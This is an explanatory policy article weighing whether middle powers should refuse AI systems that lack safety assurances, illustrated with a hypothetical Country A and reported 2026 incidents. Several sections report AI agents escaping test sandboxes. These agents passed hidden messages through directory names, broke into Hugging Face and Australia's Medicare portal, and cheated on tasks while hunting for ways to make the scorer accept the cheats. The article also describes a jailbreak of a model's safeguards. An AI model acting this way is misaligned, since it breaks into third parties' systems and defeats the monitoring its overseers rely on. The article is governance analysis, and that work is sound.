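# Refusing to import, deploy or host AI systems that lack safety assurances

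## What it means to refuse an AI system

A state refuses an AI system when it forbids people and firms on its territory to sell, use or host it. Governments can have many reasons for this, including privacy and obscenity, but the most important for AI safety is the lack of an assurance. An assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the developer, that a stated danger is below a stated level. The two most important dangers are that the system helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that it escapes its operators' control.

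Refusal mainly interests states that have no say over how developers build AI systems. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Australian and Canadian governments have no authority over a training run in California or Hangzhou, but they can control what their hospitals buy and what their data centres run. States like these, which have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in frontier AI, are called middle powers.

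A government that demands safety assurances leaves the work of finding dangers to the developer, whereas one that waits for proof of harm has to find them itself, perhaps after the damage is done. The drawback of demanding assurances is that the government will sometimes turn away a harmless model whose developer could not or would not document its safety.

### Import, deployment and hosting

An *import refusal* bans anyone from offering a foreign AI system, or a service running on it, in the country's market. A *deployment refusal* bans the use of a given system, foreign or domestic, by all users or only some, such as public bodies. A *hosting refusal* bans anyone within the country's jurisdiction from storing, distributing or running a model on servers, cloud services or repositories (websites from which people download models).

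A single rule can combine these. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. These harms are far removed from weapons or loss of control, but the ban covers both sale and use. On the day it took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of "nudification" apps on their services.

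Some refusals are narrower. The US Defense Department and other agencies keep Chinese models out of government systems, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy also proposes requiring cloud providers and the repositories GitHub and Hugging Face to refuse to host a foreign open model until they have confirmed that it passed US safety certification.

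All of these are demand-side controls, imposed by the state where people would buy, use or host the system. The supplying state imposes export controls, which restrict what may leave it or what foreigners may use. *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use* (Howard, 2026) describes one from June 2026, when the United States cut off foreigners' access to two models from the American developer Anthropic. China has drafted controls covering 23 AI technologies, which would restrict, among other things, the export of core technology for certain models with at least 2 trillion parameters, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026).

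Export controls and hosting refusals can look alike when both act on data centres. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a supplier of advanced AI chips to get a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The US government thereby controls hardware in other countries according to who rents it. Under a hosting refusal, the state where the data centre stands would decide which models may run there, regardless of who made the chips.

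The difference also affects enforcement. An exporting state can give orders to a developer on its own soil, but a refusing state may face a developer with no office, staff or assets within its borders. It then has to work through companies that do have a presence there, such as resellers, cloud firms, app stores and internet providers.

### How a model reaches a country

Many people use AI as a *remote service*. The model stays on the provider's servers, often abroad, and users send it requests over the internet through a chat window or a programming interface that lets other software call the model. The provider can close an account or block a whole country, but users find ways around these barriers. US companies officially bar Chinese users, yet MacCarthy notes that Chinese researchers and company experts commonly use American models through overseas proxies. Getting around a barrier through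 proxies, resellers, copies or other countries is called *leakage*.

A model can also enter a country as part of another product. Airbnb reportedly runs one of its customer-service applications on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MacCarthy lists Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal-services firm Harvey among other American users of Chinese models. A traveller with a complaint would have little reason to know which model was answering. A ban that covered only the developer's direct sales would miss such uses, so the definition of an import refusal includes services that run on the system.

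The third route is to download the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Ding and Anderson explain in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like such models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. No provider can cut them off by closing an account. Trager, Harack and colleagues pointed out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that running a finished model takes much less computing power than creating one. Many more people can therefore use an open-weight model than could build it.

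Finally, the developer or a cloud company may run the model in a data centre inside the country. The local regulator can then deal with a physical site and its operator. The model could need permission from the supplying state as well as the host state, since China's draft would treat deploying a covered model overseas as a technology export. Licences could be automatic where the Chinese provider owns the infrastructure.

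### Country A, Model S and Model W

A hypothetical country and two hypothetical models illustrate the differences. Country A is a middle power with competent regulators, a fair number of data centres and no frontier developer of its own. Model S is a frontier model that a foreign company sells there as a remote service. Model W is a foreign open-weight model that many people and firms in Country A have already downloaded. Neither developer has provided a safety assurance about CBRN weapons or loss of control.

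| | Model S | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Import refusal | The developer may not sell access in Country A, and nobody may sell products that run on the model. | Firms may not sell products that run on the model. The free download involves no sale. |
| Deployment refusal | Ministries, hospitals or all users must stop using the service. | The same duty applies, but inspectors cannot see copies on private machines. |
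| Hosting refusal | It has little effect while the model stays on servers abroad, and blocks any move to a local data centre. | Repositories and cloud firms within reach must remove the model. Existing downloads survive. |

### The dangers and the prohibition behind a refusal

In December 2025, 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society met behind closed doors in London to discuss which AI risks no one should ever permit. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of the session by The Future Society, the policy organisation that convened it, describes both dangers. Among CBRN weapons, the participants worried mostly about biological and chemical ones. Building such a weapon used to require years of specialist training and access to a good laboratory. An AI system that explains step by step which materials to get and how to combine them could give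 a novice much of the missing expertise.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. The London participants discussed systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown or behave differently when they detect a test. They also discussed AI that speeds up AI research until human overseers can no longer keep up.

There are already small examples of AI systems going where their operators did not intend. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI learned of this only in August, and its own review found no access to patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Ding and Anderson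 report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Neither case was a full loss of control, since people could still shut the systems down.

A refusal needs a prohibition to enforce. A simple one would forbid anyone to release a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction. The London participants discussed a similar rule, under which AI systems must not produce answers that help malicious actors develop CBRN weapons, and technical guardrails should block such answers. The Future Society presents the prohibitions as ideas with notable support but not full consensus. A rule about answers can work for Model S, because the provider can filter every request on its own servers, but it is much less effective for Model W, whose users can alter the model or run it without the filter. For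 open weights, the rule would have to cover what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

The loss-of-control prohibitions are harder for a foreign regulator to use. Participants proposed banning models from updating their own weights in real time, denying them access to the hardware they run on, and outlawing hidden communication between AI systems. Much of this activity would take place inside the developer's laboratory, so Country A could verify compliance only if the developer gave it access or if someone Country A trusted had already inspected the laboratory. Even then, as the participants noted, a model might behave well in tests but not elsewhere.

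### Protective and bargaining effects

A refusal can reduce danger in two ways. Its *protective effect* is the reduction in danger at home from not having the system there. Its *bargaining effect* is the change in how a developer or another state behaves in response to the threat of losing a market or a host. Trager and colleagues described both effects, writing that states could "protect themselves from the harms of AI" and that the "threat of being cut off from AI markets" would give every state a reason to join a common regime.

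If Country A refuses Model S, fewer people there can ask it for help with a pathogen, which is the protective effect. People elsewhere can still ask, and as Trager and colleagues note, attackers could release an AI-designed biological agent far from where it was designed. The bargaining effect might be larger. If the developer values its customers in Country A, it may let outside experts test Model S and then fix the problems they find, which would also benefit countries that never refused the model. But refusal gives Country A leverage only while the developer still hopes to sell there. Once the developer gives up on that market, Country A keeps the protective effect but loses a useful product.

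Both effects are weaker for Model W, because copies are already on machines all over Country A and the developer may earn little or nothing from them. Refusal still puts pressure on the companies that host the model, and it may affect the terms of the developer's next release.

OpenAI's Australian incident shows that refusing an AI system can put pressure on its developer without protecting the country that refuses it. The models reached the government websites during OpenAI's internal work, and no Australian customer was involved. Keeping every OpenAI product off the Australian market would therefore not have protected Australia from this incident. Only a change in how OpenAI trains and tests its models could have prevented it, and threatening the company's Australian business is one way to press for such a change.

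### From a 2023 proposal to December 2026

The idea of making access for AI depend on safety oversight owes most to Trager and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that states ban imports of goods containing AI from any country whose oversight an international body had not certified. Interest grew in 2026, probably because both the danger and the legal means became more concrete. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites. On 2 August, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*,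 quoting AFP). An argument against refusing also emerged that year. MacCarthy expects other countries to hesitate to give up Chinese models now that they have seen how quickly an American export order can make US models unavailable.

By early December 2026 no state appeared to have refused a model expressly because it lacked assurances about CBRN weapons or loss of control. This is based on public reporting, which could have missed a quiet decision by a procurement office. The publicly known refusals had other grounds. China has approved no US model for use, and its authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged American surveillance. The United States had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models in mid-October and relied partly on procurement bans, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

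Australia, which had the most direct grievance, chose regulation. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large fines, along with compulsory incident reports and outside testing. According to Computertrends, the plan also includes mandatory evaluation of open models, and the government intends to introduce the legislation next year. "This is not a technology that we can run away from," said the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. China did cite loss of control, but to justify a proposed restriction on its own exports. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the draft controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

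## Working out which dangers a refusal can reduce

Before Country A refuses a model, its government has to work out how the danger would reach its people. Someone could use the model to make a weapon in Country A, or to make a pathogen abroad that then spreads there. An AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, could escape its operators' control while working for a firm or ministry in Country A. An agent running abroad could also attack Country A's computers over the internet.

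### Weapon-makers at home and abroad

Suppose someone in Country A wants to make a chemical weapon. If the government has refused Model S, that person can't just open an account and has to find a proxy, a foreign reseller or another model. This probably stops some people, especially novices who would have used whatever chatbot was on their phone, and slows others. But the refusal protects people only to the extent that Model S is more dangerous than the models that are still legal. Refusing Model W helps less, because the weapon-maker may already have a copy.

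How much a refusal helps also depends on the type of weapon. Someone has to release a chemical weapon near its victims, so an attacker must be in Country A or get the weapon there, whereas a contagious pathogen can be released anywhere. Suppose that 1% of Model S's users, and 1% of the people who would misuse it, live in Country A. A refusal would take the model away from 1% of potential attackers if nobody could evade it, or from 0.5% if half of those in Country A found a proxy. The other 99% could still start an epidemic that reached Country A. These numbers are invented, but most middle powers have a small share of the world's users and would face a similar ratio.

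*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) classes biological misuse of AI and loss of control as risks that inherently cross borders. It proposes a binding international agreement for these risks and would leave deployment rules to each state. A refusal is a national deployment rule, so under this division Country A would be using it against a risk that the paper assigns to international agreement.

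### Agents at home and abroad

Refusal works best against the escape of an agent deployed in Country A. Such an agent can do the most damage where its operator has given it passwords, bank details or control of machinery. If no hospital or power company in Country A runs Model S, none of them will have given it any of these.

A partial deployment refusal that covered only services such as hospitals and power grids could give the government part of this protection while giving up less. Australia's digital intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access and to have a person review and approve what they do. The partial refusal would turn some of this advice into law.

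An agent running abroad doesn't need a customer, account or server in Country A to attack a website there that has a security flaw. Refusing a model could make such attacks easier, because Country A's defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* describes how Europe lost such a tool in June 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, NATO and others access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the American export order cut off their access until 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider Europe vulnerable without the model. A government that refused it would impose the same loss on itself, unless it made an exception for defenders.

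| Route to harm | Refusing Model S | Refusing Model W |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon-maker in Country A | Ends ordinary access. Proxies and other models remain. | Changes little for anyone who has a copy. |
| A weapon-maker abroad whose pathogen reaches Country A | Changes almost nothing. | Changes almost nothing. |
| An agent deployed in Country A that escapes its operators | Removes the danger wherever people obey the ban. | Removes it from firms and ministries that obey. Private copies remain. |
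| An agent abroad that attacks Country A's systems | Changes nothing directly, and may cost defenders a tool. | Changes nothing directly, and may cost defenders a tool. |

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 provide a test of the table. Both involved agents, so they leave the rows about weapons untested.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes could install software from an internal service connected to the internet, and that the agents exploited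 flaws in this service to send requests to the internet. They also used the service as a message board, encoding notes to one another in directory names. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. By 12 July, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt, one of three outside investigators, reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days looking for ways to make the scoring program accept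 the cheats.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

The intrusion harmed the United States, because Hugging Face is an American company. A US ban on selling or buying OpenAI's products would not have applied to the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The US government could instead have prevented the intrusion by regulating the tests, which it has the authority to do because OpenAI is also an American company.

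Country A has no such authority unless the tests run in its own data centres, where a broadly worded refusal to host could stop them. But the developer could move the tests to another country, and agents that escaped there could still reach Country A over the internet.

### The Medicare portal

Australia's position is closer to Country A's. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from documents the government tabled in parliament.

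As in the Hugging Face case, the agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The model also lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. Because it was never on sale, a ban on OpenAI's products would not have stopped the agent.

A better-protected portal and an earlier warning would both have helped. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, but it waited until 10 September to email the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also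 examine why the government's systems missed the breach.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A developer that Australia had already shut out would have had less reason to send the email, so refusal could make some breaches harder to discover.

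OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe three more cases, in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

### The objection from internal use

The two incidents support a more general objection to refusing AI systems, which is that the most serious loss-of-control dangers arise while a company is training a model and using it internally. By the time anyone offers the model in Country A, a refusal may be too late to reduce those dangers.

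*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use can be riskier than public use. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, designed to comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a public chatbot usually cannot do. Companies also use their best models to help build the next ones, so internal use affects what they sell later. Customers, journalists and competitors can notice when a public product misbehaves, but outsiders have no comparable view of internal systems.

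OpenAI's measurements support the objection. After the July intrusion, it tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. By its estimate, the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these figures about its own products, and they cover only one kind of misbehaviour. But if they are even roughly right, the public product is much safer than the internal system, and Country A can refuse only the public product.

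The objection is weaker for CBRN weapons. An outsider who wants help with a weapon normally has to wait until the developer releases the model, unless someone steals it first. Even if the objection is right, agents in public use are still dangerous. They may have better safeguards, but there are many more of them, and customers give them access to real bank accounts and hospital records.

### Tying a refusal to conduct before release

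Supporters of refusal can reply that Country A could refuse everything a developer sells because of how the developer trains and tests its models, including those it never releases. For example, Country A could admit Model S only if its developer isolates hacking tests, monitors its agents, reports break-ins within days and lets outsiders investigate them.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a related proposal for domestic regulation, suggests that American developers should need a regulator's permission before training a very large model, through a process based on aircraft certification. One of the main difficulties it identifies is that companies could use unapproved models internally. Country A cannot license training in California, but it could refuse products from developers that train without any regulator's permission.

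A demand about training has an advantage over a demand for documents, because a developer can write different paperwork for each country but usually trains one model for all of them. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), some researchers expect companies to give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, while others argue that the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and would cost too much to vary by market. The second view seems right for conduct before release. If OpenAI keeps its test agents contained, for example, that protects both Australia and Canada. But a change that applies everywhere would cost the developer more than a local concession, so the developer would be more tempted to abandon a small market that demanded it.

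Country A would need a law that covers the developer's conduct, not just its products. Even the EU, which has the strongest rules, may have a gap. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion never was. Apollo Research reads the Act as covering some internal use, but sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. Even on that reading, the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes into service, so it would probably not have applied to the ExploitGym runs. Other middle powers have weaker rules. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that none outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

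Country A would also have to find out what happens inside a foreign laboratory. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because regulators need information they could get only if they already had oversight. The developer may not understand what is happening either. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had made about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki over two months.

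Inspections would help, but only if the inspectors had enough time and freedom. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for the investigation and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, as 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze. The Decoder reports that METR, the research organisation behind the investigation, acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would have to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Country A would need to make access for such an inquiry a condition of sale, because the developer would have something to hide after an incident.

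Country A could run some tests of dangerous capabilities itself, but the tests can also cause incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs.

Finally, the developer has to care about losing Country A's business. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop of researchers and industry experts, warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before providers reduce their dependence on that country. Schwab and colleagues also cite Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic regulation are marginal at best and now counterproductive. He thinks they should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey agree that safety requires a say in training and testing, but they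 would get it by having mid-sized economies build frontier models together. That would take a lot of hardware, and Europe has only about a tenth as much operational AI computing power as the United States.

The aftermath of the Medicare breach gives the reply some support. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future, monitor models more closely during training and review its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Australia got these promises without refusing anything. It's hard to know how much Australian pressure contributed, because OpenAI had already tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face intrusion. The promise of faster notification probably owes most to that pressure, since Albanese had complained about the delay.

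### Choosing between protection and bargaining

Country A can justify a refusal by its protective effect alone if it fears that someone at home will use the model to make a weapon, or that an agent deployed there will escape. Such a refusal can work even if the developer changes nothing. Its success depends on how many people stop using the model and whether the alternatives they turn to are safer.

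Against a pathogen made abroad or an attack by a foreign agent, a refusal protects Country A almost entirely through the bargaining effect. It therefore needs a specific demand that the developer could meet, a way to check compliance, and a promise to lift the ban afterwards. Without these, Country A would give up a useful product and remain just as exposed. It would also need defences that still work if the developer rejects the demand, such as early detection of outbreaks and government websites that are harder to break into.

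## Judging whether a market is large enough to matter

If Country A refuses a model in order to bargain with its developer, it has to estimate whether the developer would rather meet its demand or leave the market. It also has to estimate how long it could go without the model, because a developer that expects the government to back down can wait.

### The developer's choice

A developer that cares only about money complies if leaving would cost it more than complying. Let P be its yearly profit in the market, L the share of that profit it would keep through leakage after leaving, and C the yearly cost of meeting the demand. The developer complies when

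(1 − L) × P > C

Suppose that Model S earns its developer a profit of 200 million dollars a year in Country A, and that the assurance would cost 600 million a year in outside testing, extra security and delayed releases. Even without leakage, the developer would spend 600 million to save 200 million, so it leaves. If Country A instead acts with other states, and their combined market earns the developer 1,200 million a year, the developer complies as long as leakage would preserve less than half of that profit, because the assurance would cost the other half. The table uses these invented figures, in millions of dollars a year.

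| Market | Profit (P) | Leakage (L) | Profit lost by leaving | Cost of complying (C) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 200 | 0% | 200 | 600 | Leaves |
| Group | 1,200 | 0% | 1,200 | 600 | Complies |
| Group | 1,200 | 30% | 840 | 600 | Complies |
| Group | 1,200 | 50% | 600 | 600 | Indifferent |
| Group | 1,200 | 60% | 480 | 600 | Leaves |

The group has more leverage because each additional state adds to the profit at stake but almost nothing to the cost of complying, provided the developer trains and tests one model for everyone. Losing states reduces that leverage, so if states worth 400 million dropped out, the rest would succeed only if leakage stayed below 25%.

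Country A could also ask for less. A demand costing 150 million a year would work without partners if leakage stayed below 25%. A low cost may explain why Italy, acting alone, got OpenAI to make privacy changes to ChatGPT in 2023.

Leakage weakens the pressure on the developer only if it still brings in money. A customer who buys Model S through a reseller in a neighbouring country is still paying for it, while someone who runs a copy of Model W pays nothing. Copies therefore make the refusal less protective, but the developer would still lose just as much revenue by leaving the market.

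The developer also loses less if it has more customers than its computing power can serve, because it could sell Country A's share of that capacity to someone else. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, explains that exporters might ration supply because the same hardware can serve customers anywhere.

The cost of complying depends on what rivals do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Inspections might therefore cost Anthropic little, but restrictions on its internal use of AI could cost it far more than any middle power's market is worth. Country A can reduce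 this cost somewhat by making the same demand of every developer.

### What a market is worth to Anthropic

Governments can rarely look up P, because developers seldom publish their profits by country. Some of the best public figures come from Anthropic's listing. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly 4.6 billion dollars, with nearly two-thirds of it from the United States, so all other countries together brought in roughly 1.6 billion.

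A government that counted users would get a very different impression. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude models came from outside the United States in September 2025, and that use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in America. But subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year, and most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay by usage.

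These businesses vary greatly in size. By the end of September 2026, about 250 customers were each paying Anthropic at least 10 million dollars a year, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). A country's leverage may therefore depend on whether a few such firms operate there. Anthropic's European clients include BMW, L'Oréal and SAP, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. But a multinational might be able to move its purchases to a subsidiary in another country, which would be another form of leakage.

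Profit is harder to estimate than revenue. The profit Anthropic would lose by leaving Country A is its revenue there minus the costs it would avoid by leaving. These costs include the fees it pays to sell through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces, about 16 cents per dollar by Reuters' estimate. It might not save much on computing, since many of its contracts require payment regardless of use, and it has to pay for training whether or not Country A buys anything. Leaving a country could therefore make Anthropic worse off even though, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), it made an operating loss of 8.06 billion dollars in 2025.

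Anthropic's revenue reached 11.6 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, an annual pace of about 46 billion. Suppose, using an invented figure, that it would lose 50 cents of profit for every dollar of sales it gave up. Country A's 200 million in profit would then represent 400 million in sales, a little under 1% of Anthropic's annual total. The group's 1,200 million in profit would represent about 5%. A handful of rich middle powers could plausibly account for that much, although their shares of Anthropic's sales aren't public.

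Anthropic's growth makes a market more valuable to it than the market's current profit suggests. The company has sought a valuation of about 2 trillion dollars, roughly 30 times its annualized third-quarter sales. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow enormously, and they might worry about a developer that was losing access to countries. But Anthropic had more than 130 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so Country A cannot threaten its survival and the company can afford to wait.

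### What the refusing state gives up

The same arithmetic applies to Country A. Suppose Model S is worth $1 billion a year to the country's people and firms, beyond what they pay for it, and legal substitutes could replace 70% of that value. Refusing the model would cost the country $300 million a year. If the government values the protective effect at $100 million a year, a permanent refusal would leave the country $200 million a year worse off. If substitutes could replace 95% of the value, refusal would cost only $50 million a year. Country A would gain from it even if the developer never gave in, so the developer would have good reason to believe the threat.

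A threat can also be believable for a limited time. With 70% replacement, six months of refusal would cost Country A a net 100 million. This would be worthwhile if the developer then provided an assurance that the government valued at 150 million a year. But the developer can make the same calculation and may try to hold out for seven months.

A country's losses from refusing AI systems are hard to put in dollars. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that without frontier models, a state's firms become less productive than foreign competitors and its defenders lose tools against cyberattacks. They expect most of the security loss to come later, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. This suggests that a short refusal would do a country much less harm than a permanent one.

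Substitutes exist, but they lag behind. According to the National Law Review, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. That lag may hardly matter to a firm that uses AI to answer customer complaints.

The gap can be larger for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American tests of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that later escaped from a UK test environment. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

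These substitutes may lack the same assurance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the test. If Country A refused Model S and its firms moved to a similar open-weight model, the refusal would cost little but protect nobody. If Country A refused every model without an assurance, it might have few good substitutes left. The threat is therefore most believable when at least one capable developer has already provided the assurance, because customers can switch to that developer and the others lose business.

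### Developers that hold back or resist

Even the European Union, a much larger market than any single middle power, has had to go without some products. Meta's 2024 licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can process images did not cover people and companies based in the EU. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and brought them to European iPhones in 2025. Both companies kept selling other products in the EU, so a developer that rejects a demand may risk losing much less than its whole business in the region.

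Developers can also resist large customers. On 27 February 2026, a presidential directive ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a court suspended parts of the government's action a month later, according to the National Law Review. The research organisation Forethought links the government's threats against Anthropic to the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance. Anthropic's revenue still rose from about 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter to 11.6 billion in the second. The government was demanding fewer limits on the models, not more safety, but the case suggests that a fast-growing developer can withstand losing an important customer.

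### The export order of June 2026

A supplier may also be forced to leave a market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, and only selected partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

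The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work.

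The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case it also produced code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem. Every other model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, cutting off Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers.

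On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of safeguard failures and computing power for joint research, although some of this continued existing cooperation.

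The order showed how much leverage the supplying state has. It threatened the sale of both models everywhere, and the fix took less than three weeks, so the inequality strongly favoured compliance. Country A could threaten only its own small share of those sales. Leaving Country A would also be much easier for Anthropic than obeying the American order, because it would have to block access from one country instead of checking each user's nationality.

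The episode also showed that the inequality may not decide whether a model stays. If the developer's own government orders it to leave, Country A will lose the model regardless of how much it pays or how good its relations with the developer are. The order may not be an isolated case. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and warned that this "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

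### The allies' reaction

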